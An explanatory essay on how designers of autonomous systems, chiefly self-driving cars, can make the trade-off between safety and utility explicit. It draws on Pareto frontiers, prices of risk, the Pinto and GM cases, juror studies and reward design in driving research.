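# Trading safety against utility: how to set and judge a risk budget for an autonomous system

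## Safety and utility as an optimisation problem

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions, such as a self-driving car or a language model working on a long task. Any such system that does something useful also creates some risk, and somebody has to decide how much risk is worth how much benefit. Designers often decide this by habit and judgement, but they can also write the task as an optimisation problem, in which a computer searches for the option that scores best on a stated mathematical measure. The trade-off between risk and benefit must then appear somewhere in the mathematics. A designer who works this way can set a risk budget, which is the total acceptable risk for a stated unit and period, such as one fleet of cars over one year, to be divided among actions, hazards or people. Acceptable risk is the level that a stated authority or procedure permits.

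A self-driving car is on a city street with a speed limit of 40 km/h. A van stopped at the kerb just before a crosswalk would hide anyone about to step out. Nobody is in view. How fast should the car go?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, wrote in The Conversation in 2018 that this had at first seemed an easy question. Above walking pace, Himmelreich wrote, a car cannot avoid a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is far too slow for people who need to get somewhere. Himmelreich also wrote that "algorithms become policy", because a human driver decides for only one car, while the engineers' decision applies to every car they build.

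A similar real case occurred in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to the preliminary report by US transport accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl as she crossed the street between two stopped cars near a school. The taxi had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked to under 6 mph before contact and that, by the company's own model, a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison concerns the braking after the child came into view. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the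 car had "exercised appropriate caution" before then, given that it was so close to a school at drop-off time. A slower approach would have left the car less speed to lose, but if cars always approached that slowly, every trip past the school would take longer, including those on which no child ran out.

### The terms, and a table

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) takes its definitions from the international standards for safety engineering. Harm is injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk is possible harm together with its probability. The usual way to express risk as a single number is expected harm, which in the crosswalk example is the average number of serious injuries per million passes. Utility is the benefit the system delivers, measured separately from any harm.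 In the example, the benefit is getting people where they are going, and hours of delay measure how much of that benefit the car gives up.

Nolte and colleagues also allow a wider definition of harm that includes damage to things people value, such as mobility. Under that definition lost time is itself a harm, so "harm" covers both sides of the conflict between speed and injury. Counting utility separately keeps that conflict visible. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that combining probability with severity may be adequate for minimising net harm but misses patterns such as the transfer of risk onto vulnerable people. They are right about this omission, since two designs with equal expected harm can injure quite different people. Expected harm is still a fair starting point for one car choosing a speed at one crosswalk, because much the same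 pedestrians are exposed whatever the speed.

An objective is the quantity that an optimiser maximises or minimises when it selects a design or an action. For the crosswalk, it might be hours of delay plus the number of injuries multiplied by a weight. A cap is a limit that the selected option's risk must not exceed, such as 0.5 serious injuries per million passes.

The figures in the following table are invented for illustration. They cover a million passes over a 40-metre stretch of road with the van and the crosswalk. Delay is the extra time taken compared with a car that holds 40 km/h.

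| Speed | Serious injuries per million passes | Hours of delay per million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 2.0 | 0 |
| 30 km/h | 0.8 | 333 |
| 20 km/h | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| 10 km/h | 0.02 | 3,000 |

The delay column is based on the time a car takes to cover 40 metres, which is 3.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 20 km/h. The extra 3.6 seconds per pass add up to 1,000 hours over a million passes. NHTSA put the number of Waymo cars running the system involved in Santa Monica at about 3,067. If each of them met ten such crosswalks a day, the fleet would reach a million passes in roughly 33 days.

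Each lower speed in the table results in fewer injuries but more delay, so no speed is best on both measures. A cap of 0.5 injuries would rule out 40 and 30 km/h and leave 20 km/h as the fastest permitted speed, but nothing in the table shows that 0.5 is the right cap.

The injury figures are made up, but the direction of their change follows from how cars stop. A car at speed v travels v × t during its reaction time t, then v²/(2a) while braking at deceleration a. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, used this formula to build a speed rule for hidden pedestrians, with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared. At those values, a car needs about 20.6 metres to stop from 40 km/h, 13.7 from 30, 7.9 from 20 and 3.4 from 10. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can therefore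 stop in time from 20 km/h but not from 30.

Graubohm and colleagues then simulated a car that obeyed the rule on a narrow street, where it had to pass about a third of a metre from three large parked recreational vehicles. With no allowance for hidden pedestrians, the car finished the route in 16.8 seconds. When it had to be able to stop for anyone emerging at a brisk walk (just under 6 km/h), it took 29.1 seconds and dropped below walking pace at each parked vehicle. Under extreme assumptions (sprinting pedestrians, black ice, slow reactions), it took 76.0 seconds. Some collisions were still possible on the 29.1-second drive, because even a young child can run at about 10 km/h.

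A car that never moves is the safest option in this exercise because it causes no injuries at the crosswalk, but it also makes no trips. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) simulated a less extreme case, in which a car programmed never to cross lane markings meets an obstacle in its lane. The car brakes and stays stopped, which may be safest for that vehicle but strands its passenger and makes the obstruction larger for everyone behind. Nolte and colleagues conclude more generally that developers of a car meant to provide mobility can reduce its risk to a tolerable level but can never eliminate it.

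### The Pareto frontier

When engineers judge designs on two aims, they say that one design dominates another if it is better on both, as the textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* defines it. A design is Pareto optimal, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no available design dominates it. On a plot of injuries against delay, the Pareto-optimal designs form the Pareto frontier, where one aim can improve only at the expense of the other. All four speeds in the table lie on the frontier of the options listed there.

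This idea is in common use. *Layered Safety* (2026), a study of collision avoidance, scores control designs by the smallest safety margin left during a manoeuvre and by the control effort they use, and finds that no design can be best at both. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) treats whole motion plans the same way, arguing that designers benefit from seeing the full range of optimal choices before picking one. It also notes that computing an optimal plan is intractable, because small adjustments to a path can keep improving it. A real system can therefore get near the frontier at best.

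Many systems fall well short of the frontier. Suppose a car passes the van and the crosswalk at 30 km/h over the first 20 metres, then slows to 15 km/h over the last 20, where it has a clear view. Ignoring braking time, it takes 7.2 seconds, the same as a car at a steady 20 km/h, but has the injury risk of a car at 30 km/h. A steady 25 km/h would take less time and carry less risk. If the car instead drives at 15 km/h past the van and 30 km/h afterwards, the delay is still 1,000 hours per million passes, but the car is slower where the danger is, so it should injure fewer people than a car at a steady 20 km/h. The rows of the table are therefore on the frontier only for a car that has to hold one speed throughout.

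Thornton (2018) simulated a less artificial case in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*. The car earned 100 points for completing its path, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian and lost 5 for exceeding 6 metres per second while its view was blocked. When a pedestrian was hidden behind a parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 metres per second and drew up too close behind the vehicle to steer around it. Thornton judged this behaviour too conservative. The problem arose partly because the steering program looked ahead over a distance that shrank with speed, so at low speed it could no longer find a way around the vehicle. The resulting loss of mobility did not make the pedestrian any safer, and fixing the look-ahead would presumably recover some of it without reducing safety.

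It is harder to say how much slack of this kind exists on real roads. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored recorded moments of automated driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with other road users, and found only 43 of them, or 0.23%, to be Pareto optimal. The optimal moments averaged 0.92 for safety and 0.94 for efficiency, against 0.76 and 0.80 for the rest. The method compares each moment with every other moment in the data, so a car in heavy traffic may score below a car on an open road even if it had no better move available. The moments that were not Pareto optimal were therefore not necessarily examples of bad driving.

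### Moving the frontier and moving along it

A better design brings a system up to the frontier, while better technology moves the frontier itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new sensor at the front corner of the car gives it an earlier view past the van and cuts injuries by four-fifths at every speed. At 30 km/h the car now causes 0.16 injuries and 333 hours of delay per million passes, which is fewer injuries and less delay than the old car caused at 20 km/h. Faster reactions also move the frontier. Cutting the reaction time from one second to half a second reduces the stopping distance at 30 km/h from 13.7 metres to 9.5.

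Graubohm and colleagues recommend wide-angle front sensors for this reason, and note that more room between the car and the parked vehicles also allows a higher speed under their rule. They add that a city can alter the street so that nobody can step out directly beside the lane. An example from aviation is ACAS X, the successor to the collision-warning system on large airliners. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that its developers first optimised it both to increase safety and to reduce the number of alerts to pilots, whereas in a cruder design improving one would worsen the other.

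Good engineering often makes cars both safer and faster, but someone still has to choose a speed. With the new sensor, the car causes 0.4 injuries per million passes of the van at 40 km/h and 0.04 at 20 km/h. The sensor also costs money that the operator could have spent on something else. Safety and utility conflict only when a system is on the Pareto frontier, where it can't improve one without worsening the other for a given technology and cost.

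Even on the frontier, safety and utility do not conflict if they depend on entirely separate features of a design, because an engineer can then optimise each without affecting the other. *Multiobjective Optimization* calls such aims separable and describes them as rare. Speed is a counterexample because it affects both injuries and delay.

### What an optimiser does

An optimiser is a procedure that takes a set of options, a model that predicts what each would lead to, an objective and perhaps some caps. It discards the options that break a cap, scores the others and returns the best one it has found. Gerdes and Thornton give a small example for steering:

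J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e is the car's predicted distance from its intended path at each of several future moments, δ is the steering angle, and the optimiser looks for the steering commands that minimise J. The designer sets the weights. Raising C₂ makes the car steer gently and drift a little from the path, while lowering it makes the car hold the path with sharper movements. *Multiobjective Optimization* points out that a designer who selects one option from a frontier, with or without a formula, has indirectly chosen a single objective. For example, picking 20 km/h over 30 implicitly gives injuries a weight relative to speed.

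Systems differ in when the optimising happens. A planner optimises on the road. Many times a second, it takes the latest sensor readings, compares possible paths over the next few seconds and starts the best one. A learned policy is a fixed rule that maps situations to actions. Its designers do the optimising beforehand, in training, by adjusting the rule until it scores well over a great many practice situations, and the car only applies the rule on the road. Thornton's car used a planner for steering and, for speed, a policy computed in advance from a model of the crosswalk. An engineer can usually find the weight on risk in a planner's program and change it, but changing the weight for a learned policy generally means training again, because the weight is applied during training.

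### The steps of a risk budget

Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Management Core*, divide the management of risk in automated driving into five tasks: define what risk is acceptable, analyse the risk the vehicle introduces, specify measures that bring the two into line, validate those measures in open traffic, and communicate all of it to the people concerned. They leave the definition of acceptable risk outside their own framework because it calls for negotiation across society. A risk budget cannot leave it out, and it also has to say how the total is shared. Its steps, in order, are these:

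1. Write the objective, and work out the price of risk that each option implies.
2. Choose the form in which risk enters: a price, a cap, or strict priority, the rule that no amount of a lesser good outweighs a higher one.
3. Fix the level of acceptable risk.
4. Divide that total over time and among hazards.
5. Decide who bears the risk, and who has the authority to choose.
6. Check that the system keeps to its budget once it is in use.

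## Why design practice often leaves the trade-off unstated

The first step in setting a risk budget is to write safety and benefit into one formula, and designers often skip it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have worked with numerical risk targets for decades, so critics who accuse engineers in general of pretending that a design can maximise safety and utility at once are overgeneralising. The accusation fits company advertising better. Design teams usually leave the trade-off unstated rather than deny it, and they have legal and psychological reasons for doing so.

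### "Safety first"

In June 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise wrote on its website that "Safety is what matters most" and that safety "never takes a backseat". Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, cites this in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority* as a promise that no company can keep. He points out that no chief executive will bankrupt a firm for a little more safety. Few passengers would pay $1,000 for a robotaxi ride that is slightly safer than a $20 ride with a human driver.

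In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), the economist Kip Viscusi repeats a similar argument from the US judge Stephen Breyer. Breyer imagined a regulation that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million per life. He calculated that spending at the same rate on car safety would add $48,077 to the price of a car that cut the risk of death by 5%.

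Koopman worries mainly about trust. If a company has promised unconditional safety, the public can take each embarrassing video of its cars as evidence that profit comes first. Koopman wants companies to commit instead to meeting the minimum safety requirements of everyone affected, including passengers, cities and other road users, and to publishing the results. Some of these requirements, such as not blocking a fire station's driveway, would barely affect death statistics. Koopman thinks a vehicle that fails any of them should stay off public roads, but that once it meets them all, the company may reasonably weigh further safety against profit.

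In optimisation terms, this is a set of caps, with trade-offs allowed among the options that respect them. It is more honest than the slogan, although much now depends on what "acceptable" means. Koopman acknowledges this and says society is still discussing where to draw the line between good enough and marginal.

### Margins, codes and the word "reasonable"

Engineers can settle the trade-off through an ordinary technical choice without ever stating it. Suppose a pedestrian might step out 10 metres ahead of the car at the crosswalk. A designer who assumes a one-second reaction time can let the car pass at about 24 km/h, while a more cautious designer who assumes 1.5 seconds has to hold it to about 19 km/h. Over the 40-metre stretch, the extra half-second adds about 440 hours of delay per million passes, but the design document may record only the 1.5-second reaction time.

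Whoever writes a code of practice or a regulation makes the trade-off for the engineers who follow it. Around 1970, US regulators proposed that new cars should survive a 20 mph crash test without significant fuel leakage, and later proposed a 30 mph test. They eventually raised the speed to 50 mph, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a study of a famous lawsuit over car fires. Each speed implies a judgement about how much a manufacturer should spend to prevent a death by burning, but an engineer can design a car to pass the current test without making that judgement.

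Lawyers and regulators often describe the required balance between safety and utility only with words like "reasonable" or "appropriate". Workplace safety law in several countries requires employers to take "reasonably practicable" precautions, which leaves them to work out how much precaution is enough. Similarly, the US road-safety regulator asked whether the car in the Santa Monica collision had exercised "appropriate caution". Such wording is useful where nobody can foresee every situation, but it also allows two engineers to agree that a car should pass a school at a reasonable speed when one means 15 km/h and the other 30.

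Many trade-offs never reach a document. In 2009 the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described what he called the "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off" in everyday work. Time is limited, so people who prepare and check more get less done, and people under pressure to produce check less. For instance, a test engineer with a Friday deadline may run the 200 scenarios that usually find faults and skip the other 2,000. People keep doing this because it nearly always ends well. After an accident the shortcut looks obvious, though it may have seemed sensible at the time.

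### What happened in the Pinto case

Companies also have a legal reason to leave the trade-off unstated. The best-known example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), which many accounts get wrong. On 28 May 1972, a Ford Pinto, a small, cheap car, stalled on a Californian freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award.

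People remember a Ford memorandum on deaths from fuel fires, whose figures Mother Jones (1977) published. Ford's analysts considered a change costing $11 per vehicle on 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, or about $137 million. They expected it to prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to $49.5 million. The benefit would have covered the cost only if the analysts had valued a death at about $690,000 or more.

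The heading of the table refers to a rollover test. The law professor Gary Schwartz, whose findings WardsAuto summarises, established that the memo concerned American vehicles in general and that Ford meant it for regulators. The popular story that Ford used this calculation to decide against protecting the Pinto's fuel tank from rear impacts is therefore mistaken. Viscusi (2015) still describes the memo as an analysis of rear impacts in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, although Viscusi's other article of that year describes it correctly.

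Viscusi and Schwartz also disagree about where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi traces it to typical court awards for a death, while Schwartz found that federal regulators used such a figure and that the memo did not deal with lawsuits. Schwartz's account fits the published breakdown better, since most of the $200,000 is lost productivity.

Grimshaw's lawyers also had evidence that the tank leaked at 21 mph in Ford's own crash tests, and that the results had gone up to the managers who approved the car. According to the court, Ford could have made the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 mph for $15.30 per car. In April 1971 managers had discussed a report on how much the company would save by postponing even minor fixes. The court put the striking car's speed at 28 to 37 mph, but Ford maintained at trial that it was above 50. The appeal judges had to read the evidence in the way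 most favourable to the winning side, so their account of the facts is not neutral.

It is also unclear how dangerous the Pinto was by the standards of its day. *Polishing up the Pinto* gives 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million Pintos on the road, against 7.3 for small cars generally. The car's overall death rate was 8.7% below the average for its class in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. But for rear-end collisions with fire, one Ford analysis put the Pinto's rate at 2.74, against 2.24 for comparable cars. This comparison is imperfect because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back.

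The famous memo shows little about how Ford designed the Pinto, but that does not clear the company. Schwartz still thought it plausible that Ford had turned down about $9 worth of improvements mainly to save money, knowing that more people might die as a result.

### How jurors respond to a risk analysis

Viscusi argues that car makers learned from the Pinto and similar cases that it is legally safer not to calculate the costs and benefits of safety measures. US juries commonly hear that they can award punitive damages if a company knew of a hazard, and a written risk analysis is good evidence that it knew. In one such case, in 1999, the evidence included a 1973 memo by Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer, who calculated that preventing all fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. The plaintiffs said that a safer tank position would have cost $8.59. The jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive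 damages, later reduced to about $1 billion.

GM later gave its staff a list of words to avoid in writing, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". Viscusi suspects that fear of lawsuits caused such habits but accepts that nobody has shown this.

In an earlier experiment, Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested how jurors react to companies that weigh the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. Each of 489 US citizens eligible for jury service read one version of a case about a fatal car accident. In the main versions, the manufacturer could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing the electrical system, but had decided not to. The change would have cost $400 per car, or $40 million in total, which is $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants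 read standard legal instructions and said whether they would add punitive damages, and how much. A follow-up study with about 200 more people provided the last two rows of the table.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the regulator did | no lower | $10 million |
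| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method faced a median award ten times that of the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi attributes this to jurors taking the company's figure as an anchor and feeling they had to exceed it to send a message. The effect on the size of awards is clearer than the effect on their frequency. One abstract of the study reports that risk analyses made punitive awards more frequent, while another reports only that sound analyses did not make them less likely.

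Viscusi attributes the result partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in his reply *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts the numbers but doubts this explanation. Detecting hindsight bias requires comparing people who know the outcome with people who do not, and all of Viscusi's participants knew about the accident. Viscusi also did not show that participants who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests that they may have objected to the company's weighing of lives against money, which would be a difference in values, not a mistake in reasoning. He also notes that the participants answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias.

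Viscusi's own figures give the participants some further support. The company rejected a change costing $4 million per life saved because the regulator valued a life at $3 million. But Viscusi says the typical estimate in the economic literature was then $7 million, and at that value the company should have made the change. So the participants who wanted to punish the company were not obviously wrong about its decision. Their tendency to punish it more heavily when it had valued life more highly is much harder to defend.

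### Taboo trade-offs

People react in a similar way outside the courtroom. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied what they called taboo trade-offs, in which somebody weighs a value that people hold sacred, such as a human life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In one experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital manager who had to allocate resources. In some versions the manager faced a tragic choice between two sacred values. In others the choice was taboo, because the manager had to weigh saving a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant against an ordinary value. In the first two of the paper's five studies, people responded to trade-offs between sacred values and money with moral outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reassure themselves of their own decency.

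Engineers openly make a taboo trade-off when they explicitly weight risk against utility in a system's objective. They may also make this trade-off without realizing it, and without anyone else noticing, when they choose a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

In a later review, *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with such a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. This may explain why punitive awards were least common in the last row of Viscusi's table, where the company told jurors that it had passed over this change in favour of others that might save more lives at less cost. The company was then weighing some lives against other lives. Three-quarters of the participants still favoured punitive awards.

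### When safety costs little

Some people who work on safety would say this concedes too much, because safety and performance often do not conflict. Michaels (2025), who ran OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, from 2009 to 2017, calls the belief in a trade-off between profits and safety spending "unfounded". The engineering approach associated with Nancy Leveson of MIT, who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), favors removing hazards from a design over adding backup equipment later. For example, connectors that fit together in only one way prevent wiring errors without slowing the machine.

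The conflict between safety and output also looks larger than it is when judged over a short period, because managers can measure output every month but the benefit of a safety measure may take years to show.

All of this holds for a design still short of the Pareto frontier. Designers who consider safety early have more options and can get closer to the frontier for less money.

The Ford Pinto suggests that early design work can ease a trade-off but not remove it. Ford's stylists largely fixed the car's shape before the engineers had done their work, which left only 9 or 10 inches behind the axle to absorb a crash. The engineers might have found more room if they had been involved sooner. But Ford had first planned to put the fuel tank above the axle, where it would have been safer, and dropped the plan when it interfered with the hatchback. Buyers would still have wanted both luggage space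 and a safe tank if the engineers had started earlier.

### What silence costs

Refusing to put a dollar value on safety can lead to less of it. In 1982 OSHA proposed a rule on informing workers about hazards. As Viscusi tells the story, the agency considered the lives it would save too sacred to value, so it counted only lost earnings and medical bills. The estimated benefits were lower than the costs, and the White House budget office rejected the rule. The government asked Viscusi to settle the dispute. He instead used the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people pay or accept for small changes in risk. That value was then about $3 million, roughly ten times OSHA's figure. The estimated benefits now exceeded the costs, and the rule went through.

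People appear to have died because GM avoided the subject. For years the company sold cars whose ignition switch could turn the engine off while they were moving. In 2007 it estimated that a recall would cost about $100 million, but Viscusi found no sign that anyone at the company had estimated how many deaths a recall would prevent. GM did not recall the cars until 2014. It first attributed 13 deaths to the switch and later 124. Even 13 deaths, valued at the US transport department's figure of $9.1 million each, come to $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. Viscusi admits that this comparison relies on hindsight, since GM could not have known the final toll in 2007. But it could have estimated the toll, and that might have prompted a recall.

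When organisations do not state what they would pay to prevent a death, nobody can compare those prices either. Ivey's memo valued a prevented death at $200,000, while Breyer's imaginary regulation would cost $250 million to prevent one. A society that made both kinds of decision could save more lives for the same money by shifting some of it from the second kind to the first. That is difficult in practice because a car maker and a regulator do not share a budget. But within one company, the engineers who set a car's speed past parked vans do share a budget with those who choose its sensors, so they could at least check whether they are paying similar prices for safety.

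### Finding the trade-off in a design document

Suppose a reviewer finds this requirement in the specification for a self-driving car: "The vehicle shall pass parked vehicles at a reasonable speed, assuming a reaction time of one second and pedestrians who walk." The reviewer can start with the word "reasonable" by asking what speed the current software produces, then what the next lower speed the team considered was and why they rejected it.

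The two assumptions need the same treatment. If the reviewer changes the reaction time to 1.5 seconds, or has the pedestrian run, the car will have to slow down, and a simulation will show by how much. The difference in delay and in injuries is the trade-off the team made when it chose the original numbers. The team may have chosen well, but it should document a reason other than that an earlier project used the same values.

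If the document cites a standard, the reviewer should check the standard itself. A car that passes a 30 mph crash test has met a limit that somebody else chose, perhaps years ago and for a different kind of vehicle. The reviewer should also look for lists of rejected safety measures that give each measure's cost but not the harm it would have prevented, which is roughly what happened with GM's ignition switch. A team could nearly always have done more to make the car safer, so if the document mentions no rejected measures, the reviewer should ask the team what else it could have done.

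## Writing the objective and reading off the price of risk

A reviewer works backwards from a finished document to find the trade-off, but a team writing an objective from scratch has to start by choosing units, because a formula can only weigh the harms and benefits that someone has decided to count.

### Choosing the units

Deaths are the least ambiguous unit of harm, but they are so rare that a team could change its cars' speed at crosswalks and wait years to see any effect on the death count. Serious injuries are more common, and near misses more common still. Engineers often detect near misses by the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. A car closing at 20 metres per second from 20 metres away has the same one-second time to collision as a car creeping towards the bumper ahead at 1 metre per second from 1 metre away, but the faster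 car is far more likely to hurt someone.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with distance driven per disengagement, a figure that California requires from companies testing automated cars. A disengagement occurs each time the safety driver takes over or the automation switches off. A nervous safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse while preventing collisions.

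*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built at the Technical University of Munich. The planner measures harm as the probability that a crash causes at least a "serious" injury on a standard medical scale, which excludes damage to property. The researchers deliberately leave open whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury, but their measure still implies an answer. A crash certain to break someone's thigh and a crash certain to kill would both score 1, so the planner treats them as equally bad.

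Benefits are just as hard to measure. Counting hours of delay, as the crosswalk table does, treats sixty passengers who each lose a minute the same as one who loses an hour. It also ignores the purpose of the trip. Knox and colleagues mention a passenger on the way to a drug store, who may need urgent medicine or only want a snack. Counting distance covered gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance, though most people would prefer the second.

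Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit, since a team could then add up fares, fuel, repairs and injuries without inventing weights. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, which the US transport department put at $11.6 million in 2020. That figure is already a price of risk, so the team would be using a weight that other people had debated. The total also depends on whose costs the team counts. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) points out that US courts base damages on lost income. A manufacturer that counted only its own legal costs would therefore have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

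### From a ranking to a price

Once a team has its units, the argument that it must also set a price of risk has three premises:

1. An optimiser has to select something in every situation, so its objective must rank whatever options may come up.
2. When options differ in both risk and benefit, a ranking of them implies a rate of exchange between the two.
3. A programmed rule applies its ranking everywhere the system operates.

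If all three are true, whoever writes the objective sets a price of risk for every street the car will use.

The first premise is hard to deny. A car that reached the parked van without a decision from its planner would still be moving at some speed, and even stopping is a choice with a downside. Roff (2018) likewise argues in *The folly of trolleys* that when a system pursues several objectives and they conflict, the engineer must have designed some way to prioritise them or trade them off.

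The second premise holds for any objective that adds up risk and benefit. A cap on risk makes the rate less visible, but it still has a shadow price, the benefit gained by loosening the cap by one unit. Strict priority for safety is an exception, because no finite benefit would then justify any extra risk.

The third premise needs qualifying because the same formula can produce different prices of risk in different places. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car stuck behind a slow scooter. The further the car's speed fell below its target, the more risk the planner would accept to overtake. A team therefore can't work out the price on one road and assume it holds on every other.

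### Specificity and scale

Human drivers also trade time against risk at every crosswalk, but nobody asks them to quantify that trade-off. Himmelreich attributes the difference to what he calls the challenges of specificity and scale.

A driving instructor can tell a learner to slow down near parked vans and leave the rest to intuition. For a program, engineers have to specify how much to slow down, depending on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are in that neighbourhood at that hour. They could try to avoid this work by training the car on recordings of human drivers, but the car would also learn those drivers' habits. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield varied from place to place and with the pedestrian's age, race or income. Pedestrians may also behave differently once they know that a car will always stop for them.

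The invented crosswalk figures can illustrate the effect of scale. A driver who passes ten such crosswalks a day at 30 km/h instead of 20 saves about 2.4 hours a year and causes one extra serious injury about every 460 years. A fleet of 3,067 cars doing the same saves about 7,500 hours and causes nearly seven extra serious injuries a year. The hours saved per injury are the same, but the driver will probably never see such an injury, while the fleet's operator will see them every year. Human drivers as a group would injure just as many people per million passes at 30 km/h, but each of them decides for only one car.

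### The prices in the crosswalk table

In symbols, the objective suggested earlier for the crosswalk is:

J = D + λH

Here D is the hours of delay per million passes, H is the number of serious injuries, and λ is the price of risk, in hours of delay per injury. The next table gives J for three values of λ, with the lowest figure for each in bold.

| Speed | λ = 500 | λ = 5,000 | λ = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
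| 40 km/h | 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 30 km/h | **733** | 4,333 | 16,333 |
| 20 km/h | 1,100 | **2,000** | 5,000 |
| 10 km/h | 3,010 | 3,100 | **3,400** |

The same calculation can start from a chosen speed and give the price of risk it implies. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h adds 333 hours of delay and prevents 1.2 serious injuries, or about 278 hours per injury avoided. Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h adds 667 hours and prevents 0.6 injuries, or 1,111 hours each. Slowing from 20 to 10 km/h adds 2,000 hours and prevents 0.18 injuries, or 11,111 hours each. A team that picks 20 km/h has accepted 1,111 hours of delay per injury avoided and rejected 11,111, so its implied price for a serious injury lies between those figures, even if it chose the speed by feel.

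The range is wide because the table has few rows. Suppose the team also tests 15 km/h and finds 1,667 hours of delay and 0.08 injuries. Slowing from 20 to 15 km/h adds about 5,600 hours of delay for each injury it prevents, so a team that still prefers 20 km/h has put the price between 1,111 and 5,600 hours per injury. As the tested speeds get closer together, the range shrinks towards a single figure, the slope of the Pareto frontier at the chosen speed.

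These figures show the trade-off the car makes between safety and utility. Unless the team knew the figures when it chose, they don't show what trade-off it was willing to accept.

Economists have done a similar calculation for real roads. In 1987 the US government allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and traffic sped up by about 2.5 mph in the states that did. Ashenfelter and Greenstone, in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, estimate that 21 of these states saved about 125,000 hours of travel for each additional death. At the average wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, give or take about a third. They reason that the states must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, so this figure is an upper limit on the value the states put on preventing a death.

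It comes to roughly $2.5 million in 2020 dollars, less than a quarter of the transport department's figure for that year. Rising incomes may explain part of the gap, since richer societies tend to pay more for safety. The reasoning also assumes that the states foresaw the deaths.

### Does the objective force anyone to choose the number?

A formal objective needs numbers, but a team can supply them without thinking about what they mean. Knox and colleagues found this in reinforcement learning for automated driving, where a program learns to drive by trial and error. The program's objective is a reward, with points for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones. They collected 19 publications and studied ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information to compare arriving safely, staying parked and crashing halfway. Seven of the nine rewards scored crashing halfway higher than staying parked.

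Knox and colleagues then asked how often a car could crash before its reward made staying parked the better option. The break-even point satisfies this equation, in which p is the chance of arriving safely:

score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favoured driving over not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where safety hardly matters, and the rest were for research projects. Still, all eight teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

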